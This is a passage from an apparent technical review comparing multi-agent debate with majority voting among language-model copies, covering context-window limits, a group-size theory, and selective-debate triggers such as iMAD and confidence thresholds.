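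The study also compared debate among different models with a vote among those same models, a test missing from Zhang and colleagues' work on mixed debates. Across 80 teams of three models, debate averaged 88.4% and a vote among nine answers averaged 89.4%. The difference was nearly the same on a second set of questions, but for teams of three strong models, debate was ahead by 0.4 points. Voting therefore gave most of the benefit of mixing models without the extra reading that debate requires.

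Giving the copies different personas made debates slower and less accurate. The personas included a Zen master and a forensic pathologist, and the most dissimilar ones were used for each model. Debates with personas took 1.26 times as long as plain debates and averaged 81.9% accuracy over the four tasks, compared with 84.4% for plain debates.

Token limits distorted some of the early results. When a debate transcript nearly filled the context window, the model had no room to answer and returned nothing, which counted as wrong. On GPQA Diamond, one 27-billion-parameter model scored 24% with a window of 16,000 tokens and 82% with 131,000. Debate initially trailed a vote with matching temperature settings by 1.8 points, but the gap almost disappeared when the researchers reran the affected tests with larger windows.

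On GPQA Diamond, a software error capped the reasoning of eight models at 4,096 tokens, which made debate appear to beat voting by 3.2 points. The independent answers used in the vote often hit the cap, while debaters could finish sooner by building on one another's answers. With the intended limit of about 41,000 tokens, voting scored 54.9% and debate 54.3%.

In the corrected runs, debate produced only 0.6 times as many tokens as the vote at the median, because copies that had read other answers reached a conclusion sooner. Assuming that every turn has the same length can therefore overstate how much compute a debate takes. But reading took a lot of compute here, with prompts of 100,000 to 112,000 tokens by the third round.

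### When reading takes away room to think

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, develop a theory of how many copies of a model should debate. They assume that a fixed context window has to hold both what a copy reads and what it writes, so each message from another copy leaves less room for reasoning. The table defines the symbols and gives invented values for an example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
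|---|---|---|
| $W$ | Window, the most tokens a copy can read and write together | 2,000 |
| $q$ | Length of the question | 150 |
| $c$ | Fixed overhead, such as instructions | 50 |
| $m$ | Length of a message from another copy | 300 |
| $n$ | Number of copies | 1 to 6 |
| $g$ | Room left to think | Depends on $n$ |
| $p_{\max}$ | Ceiling, a copy's accuracy with unlimited room | 0.9 |
| $g_0$ | Half-point, the room at which accuracy is half the ceiling | 400 |
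| $\kappa$ | Shape, which sets how sharply accuracy rises around the half-point | 3 |
| $\lambda$ | Error concentration, the share of wrong answers that agree on the most common one | 0.4 |
| $\rho$ | Correlation between the votes of any two copies | 0.3 |

A copy reads the question and a message from each of the other $n-1$ copies, so its room to think is

$$g = W - q - c - (n-1)\,m.$$

Its accuracy $\beta$ rises with this room in an S-shape. It stays near zero when there is too little space for a solution, rises steeply around the typical length of one, and then levels off:

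$$\beta(g) = p_{\max}\,\frac{g^\kappa}{g^\kappa + g_0^\kappa}.$$

Accuracy can rise abruptly with more tokens. For Qwen2.5 7B on GSM8K, Nguyen and colleagues estimated a ceiling of 87.4%, a half-point of 256 tokens and a shape of 6.9. By this formula, the model is right 13% of the time with 200 tokens and 84% with 400.

A vote tends to succeed if the right answer is more likely than the most common wrong one. The difference between these two probabilities is the margin

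$$\delta = \beta - \lambda(1-\beta) = (1+\lambda)\,\beta - \lambda.$$

To see what extra votes add, score each copy +1 if it is right, −1 if it gives the most common wrong answer, and 0 otherwise. The average score is $\delta$. If each score has variance $\sigma^2$ and each pair has correlation $\rho$, the variance of the mean score over $n$ copies is

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,[1+\rho(n-1)]}{n} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad \text{where} \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+\rho(n-1)}.$$

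So $n$ correlated votes count as only $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent ones. However many copies vote, this number can't exceed $1/\rho$, or 3.3 in the example. The vote is right when the mean score is positive, which becomes more likely as $\delta$ grows relative to the spread $\sigma/\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}$. Treating $\sigma$ as constant, the best group size is the one with the highest index

$$S = \delta\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}.$$

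An extra copy raises $n_{\text{eff}}$ but lowers $\delta$. To find where the two effects balance, treat $n$ as continuous and set the derivative of $\log S^2 = \log n_{\text{eff}} + 2\log\delta$ to zero. Since each copy removes $m$ tokens of room, this gives

$$\frac{1-\rho}{n\,[1+\rho(n-1)]} = \frac{2m(1+\lambda)\,\beta'(g)}{\delta}, \qquad \text{with} \qquad \beta'(g) = \frac{\kappa\,\beta(g)}{g}\cdot\frac{g_0^\kappa}{g^\kappa+g_0^\kappa}.$$

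The left side is the proportional gain in effective votes from adding a copy, and it shrinks as the group grows. The right side is the proportional loss in the squared margin, which rises without limit as the margin approaches zero. If any group does better than a single copy, the two sides are therefore equal at exactly one size, which is the best size. In the example, that size is about 3.4 copies, and checking whole numbers shows that three is best.

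| Copies | Room to think | Accuracy of each copy | Margin | Effective votes | Index, debate | Index, vote without exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,800 | 89.0% | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 88.3% | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 86.8% | 0.82 | 1.88 | 1.12 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 900 | 82.7% | 0.76 | 2.11 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 600 | 69.4% | 0.57 | 2.27 | 0.86 | 1.28 |
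| 6 | 300 | 26.7% | −0.03 | 2.40 | −0.04 | 1.31 |

With six copies, each has only 300 tokens for reasoning. Each copy is right 26.7% of the time and gives the most common wrong answer 29.3% of the time, so a vote now tends to pick the wrong answer. When the copies vote without any exchange between them, each keeps 1,800 tokens and the index keeps rising.

Debate can still beat voting if reading the other answers makes a copy more accurate. In the theory, this means raising the ceiling enough to make up for the lost room. With three copies in the example, the ceiling would have to rise by more than 2.3 points for debate to beat a vote among three. With four copies it would have to rise by more than 6.8 points, and with five by more than 25, which is impossible because the ceiling is already 90%.

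The formula makes debate look worse than necessary because, for simplicity, it applies the smaller limit even to answers voted on before any revision, when the copies have no messages to read. A system could let the first answers use the whole window and apply the smaller limit only afterward.

Self-review adds as much reading as a debate between two copies, since the model rereads one draft, but it doesn't add a second vote. In the example, its index is 0.84, slightly below the 0.85 for a single answer, unless revision makes the model more accurate.

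### Testing the theory

Nguyen and colleagues tested five open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters on GSM8K, MATH-500, MMLU-Pro and CommonSenseQA. They combined seven windows, from 1,200 to 6,500 tokens, with groups of two to eight copies, for 980 settings in total. Each copy answered once and revised once. Voting matched or beat debate in 93% of the settings. Voting's lead was statistically significant in 57% of them, and debate's lead was significant in 0.5%.

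Many of those settings are impractical. On GSM8K with the smallest window, the formula leaves fewer than 64 tokens for reasoning with four or more copies, so the researchers set the limit at 64. With the smallest window, voting led by 42.0 points overall but by 13.7 when they excluded such cases. Across all settings, voting averaged 69.3% and debate 55.0%. At the best group size for debate in each window, voting averaged 69.4% and debate 67.8%.

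The gap also closed as the window grew, as the theory predicts. For Qwen2.5 7B on GSM8K, debate and voting were less than a point apart in accuracy with 6,000 tokens and stayed level up to 32,000, but debate still required the model to process the extra text.

Other tests also suggest that the losses came from too little room for answers. With eight copies and the smallest window, two models recovered on GSM8K when the researchers guaranteed each copy 512 tokens for its answer. Moving the question to the end of the prompt changed average accuracy by only half a point, so the models weren't simply losing track of the question in a long transcript.

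Reading another answer had no consistent benefit. When one copy of a model read another's answer and both had ample room, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy fell by 2.0 points on GSM8K and 3.8 on MMLU-Pro, while Falcon3 7B's rose by 2.3 and 4.1 points. Debate may therefore justify the extra tokens needed to read another answer for some models, but these four comparisons don't show how to predict which ones.

The theory is more useful for choosing a group size. It needs only short tests of single copies with different output limits, plus a few independent answers to estimate $\lambda$ and $\rho$. With the same number of testing tokens, the sizes it chose scored an average of 1.4 points below the best available size, compared with 2.7 for the best method that ran debates. But a flexible curve fitted by machine learning did almost as well as the S-shaped formula, at 1.6 points below, and always using a single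 copy was only 4.1 points below.

Small windows also hurt self-review. Two rounds of revision with the smallest window lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 44.3 points. With larger windows, the largest gain for any combination of model and task was 6.7 points, and in six of the 20 combinations no amount of revision beat the first draft.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that debate beat a single answer with a large token limit, whereas Tran and Kiela found no such advantage with equal thinking budgets. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5 7B scored 93.7% in a debate and 88.9% alone with a limit of 8,192 tokens, though alone it usually stopped after about 275. Voting gave the same advantage as debate, which suggests that these models benefited from several attempts and not from the exchange.

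All five models write short solutions, with half-points between 137 and 478 tokens. A reasoning model that needs thousands of tokens would run out of room at much larger windows. The theory also assumes that reading and writing share one limit. If each copy has its own context with enough space for both, reading no longer reduces the room to think. Setting $m$ to zero in the formula then removes the peak and makes the largest available group the best choice.

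### Separate contexts and the opposite result

Wunderlich and colleagues gave each copy of the model its own context and found that debate did better than voting. They tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, using up to about 20 times the compute of a single chain of thought. The table shows each method's best result.

| Method | Best setting | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
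| Chain of thought | One answer | 64.3% |
| Vote | Ten answers | 68.7% |
| Debate | Four copies, two rounds | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents | Five copies, four layers | 71.4% |

Mixture-of-agents resembles debate, but each copy combines all the answers from the previous layer into a new one, and one copy writes the final answer instead of all the copies voting. Self-review scored lower than a single chain of thought at every length tested, despite using more compute.

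Debate beat voting by 13 questions out of 1,000, and each score has a margin of error of about three points. The researchers also chose the best of several settings for each method using the same questions they reported scores on, which tends to inflate the scores. The results are therefore stronger evidence that debate can match voting than that it does better.

They measured compute by estimated machine time, which also favored debate. With 16 answers written in parallel, their formulas imply that writing a token takes about 12.5 times as long as reading one. For a 100-token question and 300-token answers, the debate among four copies would take slightly less machine time than the vote among ten, despite using twice as many tokens in total. Nguyen and colleagues count tokens read and written equally. Fable's output tokens cost five times as much as ordinary input tokens and 200 times as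 much as cached ones, so the machine-time ratio falls between its two price ratios.

The two studies also differ in model size, so separate contexts may not be the only reason for the opposite order. In both, extra rounds were a poor use of compute. In Wunderlich and colleagues' debates, adding rounds lowered accuracy with two copies and made no clear difference with more than two. Adding copies helped up to four.

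The study's largest gain came from using a bigger model. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 64.3% with a single answer per question. No method raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama above 53% on the same questions, although its most elaborate settings took more machine time than a single answer from the larger model. Compression may have hurt the smaller model more, but the gap of over 11 points is much larger than any difference the study found between voting and debate.

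## Choosing which questions deserve a debate

A debate matters only on questions where it turns a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong. *iMAD* reports that this happened on 18.5% of questions in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. On the rest, debate used extra tokens without changing the result. Selective debate is meant to avoid this waste. The model answers every question once, a signal that takes little compute (the trigger) flags doubtful answers, and only those questions go to debate.

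### What a trigger has to earn

Let $A$ be the accuracy of the first answers and $t$ the share of questions the trigger sends to debate. Let $F$ be the share of all questions on which a triggered debate repairs a wrong answer, and $B$ the share on which it overturns a right one. If a first answer costs $c_1$ and a debate adds $c_2$, then

$$\text{accuracy} = A + F - B, \qquad \text{cost} = c_1 + t\,c_2.$$

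On GSM8K, the first answers in *iMAD* were right 71.3% of the time. Debating every question corrected a wrong answer on 19.1% of questions but replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 14.0%, for an accuracy of 76.4%. *iMAD* uses a trigger to decide which questions to debate, and it selected 21.9% of them. Those debates corrected 16.2% of all answers and spoiled 2.7%, which raised accuracy to 84.8%. The trigger therefore missed 2.9 points of corrections but avoided 11.3 points of new errors. A trigger that kept every correction and avoided every new error would have reached 90.4%.

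As with self-review, a debate helps on average only if the first answer's chance of being right, $q$, is below $CS/(1-CL+CS)$. Suppose debate repairs 30% of wrong answers (CS is 0.3) and spoils 10% of right ones (CL is 0.9). The limit is then 75%. A debate raises expected accuracy by 10 points on a question with $q$ at 50%, but lowers it by 6 points on one with $q$ at 90%. A trigger can therefore help by finding questions the model probably got wrong or, which is much harder, by finding errors that debate is unusually good at repairing.

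### Signs of hesitation in a self-critique

*iMAD* looks for hesitation in the model's writing. It prompts the model to argue against its own answer before confirming a choice, and to state its confidence in each side. A program then converts the question and the response into 41 numbers. Twenty mainly describe the question, such as its length and whether it starts with "why". Ten describe the initial reasoning and 11 the critique. They include counts of hedges ("maybe") and contrasts ("however"), readability scores, and the stated confidence.

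A small neural network turns these numbers into a score $p$ between 0 and 1. If $p$ is below 0.7, a debate begins. One copy of the model defends the first answer and another challenges it, for up to five rounds. After each round, a judge decides whether either side has won.

To train the network, the researchers labeled each first answer as right ($y=1$) or wrong ($y=0$). The main part of the training penalty is

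$$L = \begin{cases} -(1-p)^2 \log p & \text{if } y = 1, \\ -2\,p^2 \log(1-p) & \text{if } y = 0. \end{cases}$$

The loss is 3.7 when the network scores a wrong answer at 0.9 but 1.9 when it scores a right answer at 0.1, so the network learns to avoid giving wrong answers high scores. Two other loss terms keep the scores consistent with the signs of hesitation and with how often answers are right.

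These labels contain no information about debates. The researchers also tried labeling each question by whether debate had repaired the answer, but the network trained on those labels did poorly. Only 6% to 9% of the examples were repairs. Nearly identical responses could also get opposite labels, because one run of a debate might fix an error that another run would not.

The table shows results with Gemini 2.0 Flash. OK-VQA and VQA-v2 contain questions about images, and ScienceQA contains school science questions. "Repaired" and "overturned" are shares of all questions.

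| Test | One answer | Always debating: repaired / overturned | Accuracy | Questions debated by *iMAD* | Repaired / overturned | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 76.6% | 11.9% / 6.6% | 81.9% | 13.5% | 7.1% / 1.7% | 82.0% |
| MMLU | 86.8% | 6.9% / 4.2% | 89.5% | 7.5% | 3.4% / 1.1% | 89.2% |
| GSM8K | 71.3% | 19.1% / 14.0% | 76.4% | 21.9% | 16.2% / 2.7% | 84.8% |
| OK-VQA | 88.3% | 4.9% / 3.4% | 89.8% | 4.4% | 2.6% / 0.6% | 90.3% |
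| VQA-v2 | 77.5% | 9.2% / 5.7% | 81.0% | 7.2% | 4.3% / 0.4% | 81.3% |
| ScienceQA | 86.0% | 7.9% / 4.5% | 89.4% | 10.1% | 5.7% / 0.9% | 90.8% |

The paper's headline claims of up to 92% fewer tokens and up to 13.5 points higher accuracy come from different comparisons. The token figure is relative to GroupDebate, an elaborate five-agent method, on MedQA, and the accuracy figure is relative to a single answer on GSM8K. The trigger used 57% to 70% fewer tokens than the ordinary debate in the table.

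The savings are more dependable than the accuracy gains. Selective debate beat constant debate by more than 1.4 points only on GSM8K, and that 8.4-point lead shrank to 0.6 with GPT-5 nano and 0.8 with Qwen 3.0. Gemini's first answers on GSM8K were also suspiciously weak. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026), the same model scored 88.4% alone on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in GSM8K problems. With a better first prompt, there might have been far fewer errors for debate to correct.

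The savings also need a small correction. On GSM8K, *iMAD* reports an average of 203 output tokens with selective debate, the same as for a single chain of thought, although more than a fifth of the questions went to debate, which averages 811. If those debates were of ordinary length, the average total per question, including input, would be about 1,240 tokens instead of the reported 1,025. That is still little more than a third of the 3,446 tokens used when every question is debated.

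The trigger network seems to have picked out the errors that debate could fix, even though it was not trained on any debates. On MedQA, debate repaired 88% of the wrong answers that the trigger sent to it, but would have repaired only 31% of those the trigger skipped. On GSM8K, the figures were 86% and 30%. On OK-VQA and ScienceQA, debate repaired 100.0% of the wrong answers sent to it, which is hard to explain and needs independent replication.

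### Confidence as a trigger

A simpler trigger uses the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens. Eo, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Debate Only When Necessary*, average them over the whole response:

$$c = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} P(w_i),$$

where $w_1, \dots, w_m$ are the tokens. (For models that hide these probabilities, they ask for a confidence score instead.) If $c$ is above a threshold, the first answer stands. Otherwise, two more copies answer, and all three read one another's answers and confidence scores before revising. A debated question takes six calls, so the average number of calls is $1 + 5t$.

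The table shows accuracy on MuSR, a set of 756 questions about stories such as murder mysteries. The last column is calculated from the reported number of calls.

| Model | One answer | Vote of nine | Always debating | Selective debate | Questions debated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.0% | 44.7% | 44.6% | 45.5% | 10% |
| Ministral 8B | 51.1% | 48.2% | 48.5% | 53.7% | 10% |
| GPT-4o mini | 55.8% | 55.9% | 57.3% | 57.1% | 16% |
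| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.3% | 58.2% | 57.3% | 57.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.7% | 59.4% | 6% |

Debate can't explain all of the gain in the row for Llama 3.3 70B. The model debated only 0.4% of the questions, which is three, yet selective debate got about 11 more right than a single answer did. On StrategyQA, a set of 229 yes/no questions, the same model held three debates and gained five right answers. The selective system's first answers must have differed from the baseline's, perhaps because of the prompt, and the gains for the other models may partly have the same cause. With Llama 3.1 8B on StrategyQA, selective debate scored 71.18%, while a single answer and constant debate both scored 70.74%, a difference of one question.

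The votes in both papers may also have been much weaker than they should have been. Eo and colleagues and *iMAD* report a sampling temperature of 0, which makes a model give nearly the same response each time. If that setting also applied to the votes, there were few independent answers to count.

Averaging token probabilities over the whole response can hide a doubtful answer. Suppose that in a response of 200 tokens, the decisive digit has a probability of 0.4 and every other token 0.98. The average is still 0.977, so the system would skip the debate. Yoa and colleagues look only at the tokens of the final answer and use the least certain one to decide whether to start a debate. They also start one when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. This would catch the digit in the example if it is part of the final answer. But a final answer often copies the last line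 of the reasoning, and then its tokens can be nearly certain even if an earlier step was wrong.

The method replaces the ordinary debate with up to three rounds of advice. First, a copy of the model told to play devil's advocate criticizes the leading copy's solution, and the leader revises it. If the leader is still uncertain, another copy gives hints, and then an "expert" copy may do the same. The advisers may not state a final answer, and the process stops as soon as the leader's tokens look certain.

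| Model and test | One answer | Vote of seven | Ordinary debate | Selective advice | Tokens: vote | Tokens: selective advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, MATH-500 | 80.0% | 86.4% | 74.8% | 87.2% | 5,200 | 1,100 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, MATH-500 | 73.0% | 73.8% | 73.8% | 74.2% | 7,300 | 1,800 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, hardest MATH problems | 55.7% | 56.7% | 56.0% | 57.1% | 7,400 | 1,800 |
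| GPT-4.1 mini, hardest MATH problems | 79.8% | 84.7% | 86.4% | 86.6% | 11,700 | 2,600 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH-500 | 25.7% | 31.8% | 24.1% | 32.9% | 4,000 | 2,800 |

The two larger models matched a vote of seven with about a quarter of the tokens, which is a good result. In a test with nearly equal budgets, a vote among five runs of the method scored 88.0% with Gemini on MATH-500, compared with 86.4% for seven plain answers. But the grading may have affected these scores. GPT-4.1 mini did better on the hardest problems than on the mixed set, and the prompt required a plain number although many answers in MATH are fractions or expressions. Some of the "repairs" could be corrections of format. A useful control would be to use a vote instead of advice on the uncertain questions.

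The paper also proves a lower bound on the gain. If the trigger fires with probability $P(U)$, an adviser then supplies a useful response with probability at least $\rho$, and such a response raises the chance of a right answer by at least $\delta$, then

$$\text{accuracy} \geq \text{accuracy of the leader alone} + P(U)\,\rho\,\delta.$$

The proof assumes that unhelpful advice does no harm on average, but in many debates it does. The paper also argues that the martingale theorem doesn't apply because only the leader reads the advice, but an exchange the theorem doesn't cover isn't necessarily beneficial. In practice, GPT-4.1 mini sought advice on 22.6% of MATH-500 and gained 1.2 points, a net gain of about one correct answer for every 19 questions on which it sought advice.

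Two kinds of error remained. The leader sometimes gave a wrong answer with near certainty, so the trigger never fired. Answers in which every token had a probability of at least 0.99 were still wrong 14.5% of the time. In other cases, the leader acknowledged the flaw that the devil's advocate found but still couldn't work out the right answer.

Other systems use a different signal or respond to it differently. *SELENE* (Verma, Gupta and colleagues) looks for a mismatch between a model's confidence and the likelihood of its text. In a cascade, doubtful questions go to a larger model. According to Bouchard's *Is Escalation Worth It?*, developers mostly set the threshold for this by trial. CascadeDebate has agents deliberate before a question goes to the larger model. If the deliberation costs $d$, the larger model costs $\ell$, and the agents settle a fraction $s$ of the doubtful questions,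 deliberating first saves money when $s\ell > d$. For example, if deliberation costs a fifth as much as the larger model, the agents have to settle more than a fifth of the questions. But agents that conform to one another may settle on a wrong answer, and the question then never reaches the larger model that could have answered it.

### Disagreement shows difficulty

The main challenge to selective debate comes from Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B on 300 multi-hop questions from MuSiQue, with the documents in the prompt. Each model answered both by a vote among three answers and by a seven-call debate between two copies with a moderator. Both methods were limited to 960 generated tokens.

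Could the three votes predict when a debate would help? The researchers measured disagreement by entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of votes for answer $i$. It is 0 if all three agree, 0.92 if two agree, and 1.58 if all differ. The table recasts their results by dividing repairs by the number of wrong votes, and spoiled answers by the number of right ones.

| Votes | Llama: vote right | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Ministral: vote right | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
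|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 66 of 127 | 28% | 27% | 72 of 98 | 19% | 11% |
| Two agree | 43 of 99 | 25% | 40% | 57 of 109 | 15% | 28% |
| All differ | 12 of 74 | 26% | 17% | 18 of 93 | 19% | 50% |

Debate corrected about a quarter of Llama's wrong answers and a sixth to a fifth of Ministral's, regardless of how much the votes disagreed. The researchers could therefore use disagreement to identify votes that were probably wrong, but not to predict whether debate would correct them.

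That makes sense, because samples can disagree for several reasons. The model may have made a mistake in some of them, which another copy could point out. Or it may lack a fact it needs and guess differently each time, in which case the other copies are guessing too. Unanimity is just as ambiguous. Of the 47 questions on which debate corrected Llama's vote, 17 had three matching votes and 14 had two, so a trigger based on disagreement would have missed or only weakly flagged most of them.

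Disagreement can still be a useful trigger for debate, because there are few right answers to lose. Hu and colleagues say that it shows where debate is safe. When Llama's votes all differed, debate overturned only two right answers, but there were only 12 to overturn. When Ministral's votes all differed, debate overturned half of the right answers and still produced a net gain of five, because 75 of the 93 votes were wrong to begin with.

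The resulting rule is to debate only if all three votes differ. With Llama, it scored 45.0%, compared with 43.7% for the better of always voting and always debating. With Ministral, it scored 50.7%, compared with 49.0%. Neither gain was statistically significant. Picking whichever method was right on each question would have scored 56.0% with Llama and 58.0% with Ministral, so the rule captured 11% and 19% of the possible improvement. Some of the rest is probably unpredictable luck, since even two runs of the same method would succeed on somewhat different questions.

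The rule takes about 4.7 calls per question with Llama, because it uses three calls to vote on every question and seven more on a quarter of them. The paper's figure of 3.6 is too low. Using those seven calls for more votes instead might also have settled many three-way ties, but the study didn't test this.

Despite the equal ceiling, Llama typically generated 518 tokens for a debate and only 26 for all three votes together. The votes were in effect immediate answers, so some of the debates' repairs may have come from writing out the reasoning. On GSM8K, where the voters did reason, Llama scored 83.3% by voting and 60.7% by debating.

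Hu and colleagues then tried self-critique as the signal. On the 127 questions with unanimous votes, they asked Llama for one reason its answer might be wrong and whether it wanted to change or keep the answer. It changed all 127, including the 66 that were right, so its decision didn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. The prompt may have caused this by asking only for objections. *iMAD* also requires an objection, but its network uses the objection's wording rather than the model's decision to switch. That difference, or the stronger model, may explain why the critique in *iMAD* predicted useful debates and Llama's didn't.

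### Setting a threshold without known answers

Many of the reported gains depend on a threshold chosen using questions with known answers. Eo and colleagues chose from 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 to best balance accuracy with the number of debates skipped. When *iMAD* fixed that threshold at 0.8 for all six of its tests, Eo's method scored between 0.2 points below and 2.6 points above a single answer. *iMAD*'s own network was easier to apply to unfamiliar tests because its training and threshold came from two other datasets, one of medical research questions and one of questions about images. But the network had to be retrained for each new model, so a user who switches models needs a new set of graded answers, which can come from public benchmarks.

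Yoa and colleagues varied their probability cutoff on MATH-500, one of the tests they report results on. For GPT-4.1 mini, raising the cutoff from 0.50 to 0.95 doubled the share of flagged questions, from 21.4% to 42.8%, and raised accuracy from 74.1% to 75.1%, a gain of five questions. Neither the exact cutoff nor most of the additional advice made much difference here.

A user with no graded questions can set the threshold to fit their budget. The user can run the model on a few hundred typical questions, rank the answers by their lowest token probability, and choose the cutoff that flags as many as the budget allows. If the model's probabilities aren't available, the user can draw three answers and use more compute only when all three differ. This rule needs no tuning, but it triples the compute used on every easy question.

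Neither method shows whether the debates are worth having. One way to check without an answer key is to hold debates on a sample of the flagged questions and count how many final answers change. If a trigger flags 20% of questions and debate changes a tenth of those answers, accuracy can rise by at most two percentage points, and by less if any of the changes are for the worse.
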